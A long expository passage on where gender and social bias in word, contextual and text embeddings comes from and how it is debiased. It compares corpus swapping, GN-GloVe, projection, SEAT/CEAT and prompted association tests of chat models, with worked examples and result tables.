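Suresh and Guttag argue that knowing the source of a bias helps a developer choose the remedy, since more data helps only when a shortage of data caused the problem. The reverse inference, from whichever remedy worked to the source of the bias, may not be reliable. Embeddings are a good test of it because researchers have tried to remove gender bias from the corpus, the training, the finished vectors and the applications.

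### Swapping words in the corpus

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed copying every sentence in a corpus, swapping the gendered words in the copy for their counterparts, and training on both versions. "The woman cleaned the kitchen" then appears alongside "the man cleaned the kitchen". In the invented corpus from the beginning, "nurse" would occur 70 times among the 40,000 words near each pronoun, and the PMI difference would fall from log 4 to zero.

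In Suresh and Guttag's scheme, swapping is a remedy for historical bias, since it makes the data deliberately differ from the world. But it also makes "he" and "she" equally common, so it could remove a bias that came from a shortage of text about women, or from the effect of word frequency on cosine scores. It can also remove amplification, because the data no longer has a gender imbalance for training to amplify. A lower bias score after swapping is therefore compatible with all of these sources.

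Lu and colleagues did not swap gendered words that referred to a named person, because turning "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth" makes no sense. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *It's All in the Name* that this exception can strengthen a gender association instead of weakening it. If a text describes Tom as a powerful executive and then calls him "he", both the original and the copy contain "he" near "executive". They therefore swapped names too, pairing the 2,500 most common American first names of each gender so that the partners were about equally frequent and equally typical of their gender. They also swapped words in a random half of the documents instead of adding copies, which keeps the word counts closer to those of natural text.

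They trained word2vec on news articles and on Wikipedia, using the version that predicts a word from its neighbours, and compared WEAT effect sizes:

| Treatment | Science and arts, news | Science and arts, Wikipedia | Career and family, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.74 |
| Copying and swapping, without names | 1.05 | 1.66 | 1.79 |
| Swapping half the documents, with names | 0.48 | 1.37 | 1.45 |
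| Removing gender directions from the finished vectors | 0.30 | 1.24 | 1.15 |

The career and family test represents gender by first names such as John and Amy, so it is unsurprising that swapping other words but not names did not lower that score. The Wikipedia result is harder to explain, because the effect size rose slightly even though the swap should have made science words about as common near "he" as near "she". Imperfect word pairs may be partly responsible, since "her" is the counterpart of both "him" and "his". The effect size also stays the same when every association score shrinks by the same proportion, which may be another reason. Hall Maudslay and colleagues reported effect sizes and p-values but not the underlying differences in cosine, so a swap that removed most of the association could look like a failure.

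Brunet and colleagues showed that removing documents from a corpus can also lower a WEAT score. If the documents are accurate, however, deleting them does not correct any fault in the corpus.

### Changing the training objective

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, left the corpus alone and changed the loss that GloVe minimises. Their method, GN-GloVe, reserves the last number in each vector for gender and tries to keep gender out of the others. The new loss is

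J = J_GloVe + 0.8 × J_D + 0.8 × J_E

J_GloVe is the ordinary GloVe loss. The other two terms work as follows, where g is the last number in a word's vector and **a** is the list of all the others:

- J_D is minus the absolute difference between the sum of g over male words, such as "father", and the sum over female words. Minimising it pushes the two groups apart on the last number.
- J_E is the sum of (v · **a**)² over neutral words, where v is the average difference between male and female words in the other numbers. Minimising it makes neutral words perpendicular to v.

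Anyone who wants vectors with less gender information can drop the last number.

In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the average projection of occupations on the direction from "she" to "he" was 0.080 with GloVe and 0.052 with GN-GloVe. The method also helped a coreference system. The test used sentences from WinoBias, a collection about 40 occupations by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. In half the sentences the pronoun fits the gender that dominates the occupation, and in the other half it does not. The system did better on the stereotypical half by 30.2 points with GloVe vectors, 20.5 with GN-GloVe and 16.1 with GN-GloVe minus the last number. (The points are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.)

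Reducing the bias in GloVe by changing its training objective doesn't show that it is a learning bias. J_E would push "nurse" away from the gender direction even if ordinary GloVe had reproduced the associations in the text exactly. In that case, nothing was wrong with the original training, and the new objective helps by making the vectors a less faithful record of the corpus.

### Projecting gender out of finished vectors

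Developers who download an embedding usually cannot retrain it. The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues needs only the vectors and some word lists:

1. Find the gender direction from the ten pairs, such as she–he.
2. Neutralise every word that is not gendered by definition, by subtracting its component along that direction and scaling the result back to length 1.
3. Equalise pairs such as grandmother–grandfather. Both words get the pair's average in everything except gender, and gender components that are equal and opposite.

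The third step, equalising, is necessary because paired words differ in more than gender. Suppose each word vector has three numbers, and the first represents gender. After neutralising, "babysit" is (0, 1, 0). If "grandmother" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "grandfather" is (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48), their cosines with "babysit" are 0.80 and 0.64. Equalising changes the two vectors to (0.65, 0.72, 0.24) and (−0.65, 0.72, 0.24), and both cosines become 0.72. But it also removes real differences in meaning, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb.

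Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 new analogies from the treated vectors and again asked crowd workers to judge them. The share that most workers considered stereotyped fell from 19 to 6 per cent. Scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed.

The result of debiasing depends heavily on which words are left alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues began with a list of 218 gendered words to leave alone and used a classifier to extend it to 6,449. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the longer list included "wolf cub" and "Au Lait" but not "godfather". They also checked which of the strong analogies in the original vectors survived debiasing, a stricter test than generating new ones. With this list, 80.0 per cent of the stereotyped analogies survived but only 16.5 per cent of the appropriate ones. They then kept the same projection but neutralised a word only if it scored higher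 on a direction built from stereotyped pairs, such as doctor–midwife, than on one built from pairs such as man–woman. This preserved 36.7 per cent of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9 per cent of the appropriate ones.

### When projection is equivalent to a better corpus

Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved a theorem about projection. Let M be the matrix that training factorises, which for SGNS is the shifted PMI matrix, and let S be a set of word pairs such as (she, he). They call a word w unbiased with respect to S if

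M(w, x) = M(w, y) for every pair (x, y) in S

For SGNS, this means that w is as likely to occur near x as near y. Let B be the span of the differences x − y for every pair, meaning every vector that adding and scaling these differences can produce. For each word w outside S, let w′ be its vector minus the part that lies in B. By the theorem, the matrix reconstructed from these new vectors is unbiased with respect to S.

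The proof has three steps, in which x_c and y_c are the context vectors of x and y:

1. If the original vectors fit M perfectly, then M(w, x) − M(w, y) = w · (x_c − y_c).
2. If every context vector is the word vector multiplied by the same constant λ, the right-hand side equals λ w · (x − y).
3. The new vector w′ is perpendicular to everything in B, including x − y. Replacing w with w′ therefore makes the difference zero for every pair in S.

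So, for the chosen pairs, projection gives the same result as perfect training on a corpus without the bias. This holds only under strict conditions. Vectors with a few hundred dimensions do not fit M perfectly, and context vectors are only roughly multiples of word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues also depart from two conditions that a developer could meet. They remove one principal component instead of the whole span, and they first scale the vectors to length 1, which destroys information needed to reconstruct M.

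The theorem shows that the source of a lean cannot be inferred from the remedy that removes it. It assumes a perfect fit, so training has added nothing and any lean in the vectors was already in the corpus, yet changing the vectors removes it completely. Projection would work just as well on a lean that training had created, such as the male lean that "architect" acquired in SGNS. Someone who saw only the treated vectors could not tell whether the lean had come from the corpus or from training.

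### What projection leaves behind

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that a word's former lean remains easy to recover after debiasing. They examined the Google News vectors before and after Bolukbasi and colleagues' treatment, and compared ordinary GloVe with GN-GloVe. They left out words that are gendered by definition and ran three main tests:

- They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender, had a program sort them into two clusters without telling it about gender, and checked how well the clusters matched the former leans.
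- They trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and had it guess the former lean of 4,000 others from their vectors.
- They counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had leaned male, and correlated this number with the word's own former bias.

| Test | Google News, before and after | GloVe and GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match former lean | 99.9%, 92.5% | 100%, 85.6% |
| Classifier guesses former lean | 98.3%, 88.9% | 98.7%, 96.5% |
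| Correlation with male neighbours, all words | 0.74, 0.69 | 0.77, 0.74 |
| Correlation with male neighbours, professions | 0.75, 0.61 | 0.82, 0.79 |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent on the first two tests. Associations also remained significant on WEAT when first names represented gender. Gonen and Goldberg explain that debiasing changes a word's position relative to "he" and "she" but hardly changes its similarity to other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

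These results do not contradict the theorem. Suppose that vectors have three numbers and that she − he lies along the first:

| Word | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (2, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| midwife | (2, 3, 1) | (0, 3, 1) |
| engineer | (−2, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |

After projection, all three words are exactly neutral between "she" and "he". But the cosine between "nurse" and "midwife" has only fallen from 0.96 to 0.95, so any clustering program would still group them together and put "engineer" elsewhere. The words can also keep part of their lean on other gendered pairs. If policewoman − policeman is (2, 0.5, −0.5), its dot product with "nurse" falls from 5.5 to 1.5 and with "engineer" rises from −5.5 to −1.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues make the same point about "policeman" and "policewoman", and suggest that it may explain Gonen and Goldberg's clusters.

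Adding pairs to S is not a complete solution. In a space of 300 dimensions, 300 pairs with linearly independent differences span the whole space, so projection would reduce every neutral word's vector to zero. The theorem would still hold, since a zero vector is equally close to everything, but the embedding would be useless.

Some of the separation that remains after debiasing may not be gender bias. The most female-leaning words in the Google News test included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning included "rookie" and "training camp". A program could separate many such words by topic even if the corpus described women and men in the same way. Gonen and Goldberg had no embedding trained on unbiased text, so they could not measure how much separation topics alone would produce.

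Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that swapping gendered words and names in the training text reduced a measure of how well clusters of words match their former gender lean by 58 per cent on news text and 39 per cent on Wikipedia. Projection reduced it by only 11 and 1 per cent, even when the same names served as extra pairs to equalise. But a classifier could still guess the former lean of 88.9 per cent of words in the Wikipedia vectors trained on swapped text. They note that some of the remaining links between words may be legitimate. "Engineer" and "car" may both lean male, but they also belong together for reasons unrelated to gender.

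Topical associations between words can still cause problems in an application. Gonen and Goldberg worry about a hiring program that learns to favour men from past decisions. Even if the program never sees an applicant's gender, it can use hobbies or job titles as a substitute, and debiased vectors retain those cues.

### Correcting the application

The WinoBias study is useful here because it tried an early and a late correction, separately and together. Zhao and colleagues first replaced people's names with neutral labels. They then debiased the resource that each coreference system relied on, added gender-swapped copies of its training text, or did both. For a neural system the resource was a table of GloVe vectors. For an older system it was a list of how often each phrase occurs in male and female contexts. These were the gaps between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences on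 the harder half of the development data, in F1 points:

| Correction, after replacing names | Neural system | Older system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 9.1 |
| Debiased vectors or lists | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| Gender-swapped training text | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Both | 1.1 | 1.9 |

For the neural system, debiasing the vectors alone reduces the gap by 13.4 points, and swapping the training text alone reduces it by 15.4. These reductions add up to 28.8 points, more than the whole gap, so the effects overlap. Considered alone, each correction seems to show that most of the bias came from the place it corrected, which can't be true of both. This is the problem with the order of changes described earlier.

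The older system gives a more useful comparison, because balancing the lists almost closed the gap while swapping the training text hardly affected it. This is good evidence that the bias entered the system through the lists. The bias may have originated earlier, though, since other researchers had compiled the lists from large collections of text.

Lu and colleagues found that a correction did not last in one case. They measured how differently a coreference system scored "he" and "she" in sentences such as "The doctor ran because he was late." In a system that kept its word vectors fixed, projection reduced the average difference from 3.00 to 2.03, swapping gendered words in the training text reduced it to 1.03, and using both reduced it to 0.51. Another system adjusted its vectors while learning the task. Debiasing the vectors before training reduced the difference only from 2.95 to 2.50,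 and they concluded that the system had relearned the bias. Debiasing the vectors after training reduced the difference to 0.90, but accuracy fell by three points because the rest of the system had adapted to the old vectors.

The relearning suggests that the coreference training text had its own gender bias. That is plausible, because Zhao and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of the people referred to by gendered pronouns in the same collection were male. But projection leaves traces of gender in the vectors, and the system may have used these to rebuild what it removed.

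In *Bias in Word Embeddings*, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2020) compared correcting the vectors with correcting a classifier that used them. They trained GloVe on the German Wikipedia and on social media posts about German politics, then trained a classifier to predict whether a word is positive or negative. First names should score zero because they are neither, but the classifier gave German names positive scores and foreign names negative ones. Making supposedly neutral words perpendicular to the direction from bad to good reduced the bias, but adjusting the classifier's learned boundary reduced it much more. The classifier had learned other associations in the vectors that the first correction did not cover, which fits Gonen and Goldberg's findings.

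The classifier learned from words labelled as positive or negative, so apart from the names' vectors, it had little basis for treating Turkish names differently from German ones. The bias came from the embedding, but the most effective place to remove it was probably the classifier.

In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) found that standard debiasing of word embeddings can increase the bias of a program that later uses them to predict people's occupations. They attribute this to a "less noisy channel" for gender information. Words such as "she" keep their gender information after debiasing while other words lose much of theirs, which may make gender easier for the program to isolate. A fairly small change to the method reduced bias and kept accuracy high. The original result means only that removing part of a bias can have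 the opposite effect from removing all of it. It does not show that the embedding was free of bias.

Researchers have since asked the same question about language models, which developers first train on general text and then fine-tune for a particular task. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that reducing bias before fine-tuning can make the final model less biased. Its experiments covered four tasks with known sources of bias, including hate-speech detection and coreference. But Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that correcting the general model may not help after fine-tuning, and that careful selection of the fine-tuning data is more promising. The earlier training still mattered, since they could not remove a pre-trained model's bias simply by changing how often words occurred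 together in the fine-tuning data.

*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) returns to this comparison, and its title suggests that the later stage matters more. In Itzhak and colleagues' 2025 experiment on cognitive biases, models with the same general training resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning did, which points to the earlier stage. The two results are compatible, because general training can be the main source of a bias even if fine-tuning is the easiest place to reduce it.

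### What a successful remedy proves

If correcting a stage removes a bias, the bias must have started at that stage or passed through it, just as a filter on a kitchen tap removes lead whether it came from the mains or the pipes in the house. For embeddings, this is weak evidence of origin, because bias from society or the corpus also passes through training and the vectors before it reaches an application.

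In the earlier example, where the score was 1.2, swapping gendered words would remove the lean from the text, and projection would remove it from the vectors. Either method would reduce the score to zero and so seem to account for all of it, but neither would show that training had doubled the lean.

A remedy that fails can be better evidence of a bias's source than one that works. In Suresh and Guttag's hiring example, adding more records of women did not improve the model, which is evidence against a shortage of data as the cause. But a failure is informative only if the remedy made the intended change at the stage where it was applied. After swapping gendered words in a corpus, a researcher can count whether "nurse" now appears equally often near "he" and "she". If it does, and different tests still find gender bias in the vectors, the remaining bias must come from other associations in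 the text, from training or from the tests. If it does not, the swap was incomplete, and the failure is no reason to look for the source elsewhere.

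## Contextual and text embeddings in current language models

A contextual model has no single vector for "nurse" that a researcher could measure and adjust. The word gets one vector in a sentence about a hospital ward and another in a sentence about a nurse shark. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reported that in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, a single fixed vector could account, on average, for less than 5 per cent of the variation among a word's contextual vectors. One gender score for "nurse" is therefore an average over very different vectors. It may still be a fair summary, because the 5 per cent figure applies to the whole vector, and the part that associates the word with "she" might vary less than the rest.

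Context removes some faults of the older embedding tables. For example, a contextual model can give the pronoun "hers" and the medical trial HERS different vectors, even when both are in lower case. Text embedding models bring back a similar problem on a larger scale because they turn a whole passage into one vector, often by averaging the contextual vectors of its words. A search program turns a query into a vector in the same way, then returns the passages with the nearest vectors. Recruitment software can use this method to match CVs to job advertisements.

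A passage vector combines topic, style and names, so aggregation bias now means merging the features of a text rather than the senses of a word. *What is in a name?* (2025) compared a short story with two variants, one that changed only the names and one that kept them but reversed the meaning. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large gave the reversed story a higher similarity to the original (0.808) than the renamed one (0.741). Names also signal gender and ethnicity, so they could affect a search unrelated to either.

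### The added stages

Developers of current models add several kinds of training after the initial training on a corpus, so some of Mehrabi and colleagues' types of bias that hardly applied to word2vec become relevant.

| Stage | What it does | What changes in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict hidden or next words in a very large corpus | Representation bias is hard to check, because developers often do not disclose the corpus |
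| Contrastive training | A text embedding model learns to place paired texts close together | User interaction and popularity bias can enter the vectors if the pairs come from clicks |
| Instruction tuning | The model learns from examples of tasks and good responses | The people who write the examples decide what counts as good |
| Preference training | A chat model learns from people's choices between answers | The raters' judgements become a source of label bias, in Shah and colleagues' sense |
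| Synthetic data | Another model writes some of the training examples | The new model can inherit the other model's bias |

Contrastive training resembles negative sampling, with passages in place of words. For each query, the program compares the correct partner with other passages and minimises

−log [ e^(s₊/τ) / Σ e^(sᵢ/τ) ]

Here s₊ is the cosine between the query and its partner, the sum runs over all the passages including the partner, and τ is a small constant. With τ = 0.1, a partner cosine of 0.8, and cosines of 0.7 and 0.3 for two other passages, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.32. Moving the passage at 0.7 further from the query would lower the loss more than moving the one at 0.3.

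PMI appears here too, because the loss is smallest when sᵢ/τ equals the PMI of the query and passage plus a constant for that query, if the other passages are drawn at random. But this PMI is based on which texts were paired, not which words occur together. Suppose the pairs come from the log of a recruitment site, where people who search for "nurse" open a woman's CV four times as often as an equally common man's CV. The ideal cosines would then differ by 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. Like SGNS, a real model cannot fit every pair exactly, but training would push the cosines toward this difference even if the words in the CVs were the same.

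Many companies do not disclose their training corpora, so outside researchers cannot use most of the methods for finding a bias's source. They cannot count how much of a corpus comes from Nigeria, for example, trace a score to documents, or compare the text's associations with the model's. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, could not study GPT-3 systematically because they had access to neither its training data nor its vectors. OpenAI sells access to text embedding models, so researchers can measure bias in those models' vectors, but they cannot compare it with the corpus.

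### SEAT and CEAT

WEAT needs one vector per seed word. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) adapted it by inserting the seed words into sentences that add little meaning, such as "This is Katie." and "This is evil." Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) applies the WEAT formula to the vectors of these sentences.

May and colleagues used SEAT to test seven encoders, from averaged GloVe vectors to BERT. The older ones showed most of the biases that Caliskan and colleagues had found, but BERT showed few. Mehrabi and colleagues' survey cites this as a sign that newer methods such as BERT are more immune to bias, though it adds that they may not be free of it. May and colleagues were more cautious, writing that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence, and they doubted that the test worked properly on the newer models. For BERT,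 the association of gender with mathematics and the arts had a p-value of 0.00001, while the nearly identical test for science and the arts had one of 0.14.

*Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022) repeated the tests and found a coding error. For ELMo, the original program had retrieved vectors based on a word's letters instead of its contextual vectors. BERT's scores also rose, which Husse and Spitz attribute to cleaner template sentences and a different version of the model. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) reused the code and so had the same error. It uses the vector of the seed word within the sentence instead of the vector of the whole sentence. Its results also varied greatly with the version of the model. For biases against people in two groups at once, such as Black women, 71 per cent of tests were significant in one version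 of BERT and 38 per cent in another.

Guo and Caliskan replaced the artificial sentences with real ones. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) has four steps:

1. Collect sentences containing each seed word from a year of comments on the website Reddit.
2. Compute the word's vector in each sentence.
3. Draw one vector at random for every seed word and calculate a WEAT effect size. Repeat this 10,000 times.
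4. Combine the results into a weighted average, Σ vᵢ ESᵢ / Σ vᵢ.

ESᵢ is the effect size of draw i. The weight vᵢ is 1/(Vᵢ + σ²), where Vᵢ is the variance within the draw and σ² is the variance between draws. Three draws with equal weights and effect sizes of 1.2, 0.6 and −0.3 would average 0.5, even though the association is reversed in the third. Guo and Caliskan therefore also report the distribution of effect sizes.

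These are the effect sizes for three of WEAT's original tests:

| Model and test | Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | European and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant | Male and female names, career and family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe, SEAT (May and colleagues) | 1.56 | 0.52 | 1.74 |
| ELMo, SEAT (May and colleagues) | 0.42 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| ELMo, SEAT (Husse and Spitz) | 1.18 | 0.37 | 1.38 |
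| ELMo, CEAT (Guo and Caliskan) | 1.40 | 0.49 | 1.27 |
| BERT, SEAT (May and colleagues) | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| BERT, SEAT (Husse and Spitz) | 0.93 | 0.68 | 1.05 |
| BERT, CEAT (Guo and Caliskan) | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2, CEAT (Guo and Caliskan) | 0.14 | −0.19 | 0.36 |

BERT's apparent immunity therefore mostly disappears in the later studies, but the scores are still unstable. BERT's CEAT score of 0.92 for career and family falls to 0.41 when Guo and Caliskan use the same set of sentences for every model. Husse and Spitz found that the sentence and word versions of SEAT correlated at 0.84 in ELMo and −0.44 in BERT across eight tests. Eight tests are too few to show that the relationship in BERT is negative, but two versions of one method should agree more closely than this.

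Low scores for GPT-2 are especially hard to interpret. On CEAT, GPT-2 associates pleasant words slightly more with weapons than with musical instruments (−0.27). Guo and Caliskan suggest that negative results arise because seed words often appear in contexts that contradict the stereotype. It is at least as likely that CEAT doesn't work on GPT-2, in which case the low scores for race and gender are weak evidence about bias. CEAT's p-values don't help, because they depend on the number of draws. With the same model and seed words, five tests were significant with 10,000 draws but not with 1,000.

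Guo and Caliskan found that bias decreased from ELMo to BERT to GPT to GPT-2, as the vectors became more dependent on context. But the models also had different training texts, including news for ELMo, books and Wikipedia for BERT, and web pages for GPT-2, and Guo and Caliskan could not afford to train them all on one corpus. When Husse and Spitz added two newer models, OPT and BLOOM, the pattern disappeared.

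*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) calls SEAT ineffective for BERT because four of its six tests found no significant bias in a debiased version of the model. That argument is weak by itself, since successful debiasing would produce the same result. The failed controls and the disagreement between versions are better reasons to doubt SEAT.

### Social bias in text embedding models

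*Bias in Text Embedding Models* (2024) noted that few systematic comparisons of such models existed, and that leading developers tested their own models on widely varying benchmarks. *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (2024) compared models' bias with their rank on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which is based on 56 datasets. Higher-ranked models tended to show more bias, with a correlation of 0.77. Better models may pick up more of the associations in text, including biased ones.

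*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT to the embedding models of the Gemma and Qwen3 families, using 20 job postings in "agentic" language, which emphasises qualities such as assertiveness, and 20 in "communal" language, which emphasises qualities such as helpfulness. The agentic postings leaned more towards male words than the communal ones did. The paper concludes from this that the communal postings must be closer to female words than to male ones, but that does not follow from a WEAT effect size, which could be the same if both sets leaned male and the agentic one leaned further.

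*Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) tested a model before and after contrastive training for matching jobs with skills. Gender was significantly associated with occupation both times. The effect size stayed about the same on one SEAT test and rose on another, which used occupations from a European job classification. The training did not remove the stereotypes, but the developers had not designed it to.

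Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, asked whether the method of further training matters. Yadav used 99,000 biographies of people in 28 professions and calculated the average cosine between men's and women's biographies within each profession. A lower value counted as more bias. These were the results for E5, a multilingual text embedding model:

| Version of E5-Base | Average cosine |
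|---|---|
| Original | 0.776 |
| After training to separate relevant from irrelevant texts | 0.764 |
| After distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's output | 0.599 |

The small drop could be chance (p = 0.22), but distillation lowered the value in all 28 professions. Yadav concludes that distillation increases bias, but the measure doesn't establish this because it doesn't compare biographies of the same gender. If distillation pushed all biographies apart equally, regardless of gender, the value would fall without any change in how the model treats gender. Yadav also found that the difference between the models became unstable and sometimes reversed after subtracting the average vector from each vector, which also suggests that the drop may not reflect a change in gender bias.

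The second benchmark in the study measures whether a sentence's context is closer to a stereotyped ending than to one that contradicts the stereotype. For professions, the difference was 0.0018 before distillation and 0.0129 after. Yadav tested whether each value differed from zero, but not whether the two differed from each other, so the comparison provides modest support.

The study's statistical warning is better supported. An early version of the analysis treated every pair of biographies as an independent observation, with up to 290 million pairs in one profession, so a difference of 0.0046 between two models had a p-value of practically zero. Comparing the models across 28 professions avoids that mistake.

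### From vectors to a ranking

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested GloVe, fastText and seven newer models on the same hiring task. They used 24,000 artificial CVs, each with a short biography and two suitability scores, one fair and one deliberately biased by gender. For each embedding, they trained one program to guess the applicant's gender and a second to predict the biased score, as a company with prejudiced hiring records might do. They then compared the second program's top 100 applicants with the top 100 by the fair score. Their published figures imply that the fair top 100 contained 51 women and 49 men.

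They did this with the original biographies and with "scrubbed" ones, from which names, pronouns and titles had gone:

| Embedding | Gender guessed from scrubbed text | Qualified women found, original and scrubbed (of 51) | Qualified men found, original and scrubbed (of 49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 74.5% | 21, 33 | 48, 41 |
| GloVe | 75.7% | 18, 31 | 48, 40 |
| BERT | 77.4% | 20, 34 | 45, 40 |
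| all-mpnet-base-v2 (contrastive training) | 75.4% | 21, 34 | 44, 39 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 80.2% | 24, 36 | 47, 42 |

Every embedding kept enough gender information for the program to learn the prejudice in the scores. Because the bias began in those scores, most of the gap between women and men is measurement bias. The embedding let the program apply that bias. Scrubbing the text narrowed the gap for every model but left gender cues in the word choice.

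The OpenAI model retained the most gender information after scrubbing, yet the program that used it also found the most qualified women, so the amount of gender information in the vectors was a poor guide to the ranking. Differences of two or three applicants between embeddings may be due to chance, especially because Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tuned each program separately. Contrastive training made little difference to the gender information. The program predicted gender correctly for 77.0 per cent of applicants with the original MPNet model and 75.4 per cent with the contrastively trained version, all-mpnet-base-v2.

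A trained scoring program produced the ranking, not a search for the nearest vectors. Yadav did not measure search results either. So an employer who searches CVs with an embedding model has good evidence that the vectors contain information about gender, but little evidence of how much this affects the ranking of equally qualified women and men.

### Word associations in generated answers

Tests of vectors do not show what a chat model will write, because instruction and preference training change its answers and it can refuse to answer. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore turned the association test into a prompt in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. The model receives a list of words and has to write one of two names or group labels after each. When they asked GPT-4 to choose between "boy" and "girl" for seven sciences and seven humanities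 subjects, it chose "boy" for five of the sciences and "girl" for five of the humanities. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The published formula is ambiguous because it divides by the number of words assigned to each group, while an example in the paper divides by the number of words of each kind. In that example, Julia gets three of the seven wedding words and Ben gets six of the seven office words. The paper's calculation gives 0.29, but its formula gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35.

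Bai and colleagues used 33,600 prompts to test eight chat models indirectly for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias for 19 of them. On a standard direct test, whose questions don't give enough information to answer, GPT-4 had correctly said so 98 per cent of the time. Passing a direct test is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass an indirect one. However, the indirect prompts force a choice, and a model that has to assign "physics" to a boy or a girl can avoid a pattern only by balancing its answers.

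GPT-4's answers correlated with WEAT scores from two OpenAI text embedding models at 0.36 across prompts and 0.72 across stereotypes. The scores seem to indicate which stereotypes are strong in GPT-4's answers, but not the result of a particular prompt. GPT-4's own vectors were unavailable, so part of the mismatch may come from comparing different models. With an open Llama model, the two measures also agreed for whole stereotypes but not for single prompts.

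In a second task, GPT-4 divided two roles between two people, such as leading a workshop on weddings or one on management. A one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 73 per cent. The association score predicted decisions better than the embedding score did. But GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, so its first answer may have influenced its second. The roles also matched the association test closely, and Bai and colleagues found less bias when they asked about one person at a time.

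They hypothesize that preference training may have amplified the bias in such comparisons, because the raters also compare answers in pairs. Testing this would require measuring the bias in the same model before and after preference training.

Later studies have used the prompted test on other groups and models:

- *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias when it asked seven models directly. In the association test, most of them paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.
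- *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers with and without a reasoning step. As the title indicates, reasoning reduced the bias only in some cases.
- *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) applied the test to models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to study attitudes to a way of speaking. Some models did not follow the required format, and the study excluded any answer with fewer than half of the word pairs. If a model tends to break the format when a question is sensitive, such exclusions could distort its score.

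Many chat systems use text embeddings to find passages and add them to the prompt, and these passages can also influence answers. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) gave models a collection of stereotyped documents to search. On questions about nationality that the context did not settle, GPT-3.5's bias score rose from 17.8 to 24.1, although the documents did not cover nationality. A small Qwen model's bias score for sexual orientation did not change. These results show how the documents affected answers, but not whether the embedding preferred stereotyped passages.

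A bias can also begin after training. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can form new social biases as they try out options and adapt. Inspecting the training corpus would not reveal such a bias, so it is closer to algorithmic bias in the strict sense than any bias in static word embeddings.

### Model-written text in later corpora

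Chat models complete the feedback loop between data, algorithm and user that Mehrabi and colleagues describe, which word2vec barely did. People publish the models' answers online, where the next web crawl can collect them. Guo and Caliskan warned of this kind of "AI bias feedback cycle". Synthetic training data shortens the loop further because one model's output goes directly into another's training, without the user who comes between algorithm and data in the survey's diagram.

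Adding model-written text to a corpus can strengthen or weaken a stereotype, depending on how it differs from the text already there. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, Smith et al. (2025) used a version of the direct bias measure to compare writing by people and by several language models. Human texts were most strongly associated with White men, while those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leaned towards White women. Texts by Gemma-7B and Gemini Pro were closest to neutral. If this holds more widely, adding GPT-4's writing to a corpus would weaken some associations and strengthen others, and a corpus with several models' output would mix their biases. Smith et al. did not train a new model on these texts, so they did not measure how training on model output changes bias.

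### What carries over from SGNS and GloVe

Findings about the limits of bias tests have carried over best from static word embeddings to contextual and text embeddings, while findings about how training affects associations mostly have not. The latter depend on counts from a known corpus.

| Finding for SGNS or GloVe | Status for newer models |
|---|---|
| Vectors contain social stereotypes | Carries over, but the measured strength varies greatly with the test |
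| Seed words can change a result | Carries over; the surrounding sentence and the version of the model now matter too |
| Bias in vectors is an unreliable guide to an application | Largely carries over, though prompted associations predict closely matched decisions |
| Removing explicit gender leaves cues that a program can recover | Carries over to scrubbed text |
| PMI between words gives the ideal dot products | Does not carry over to contextual vectors; contrastive training has a PMI of its own, between paired texts |
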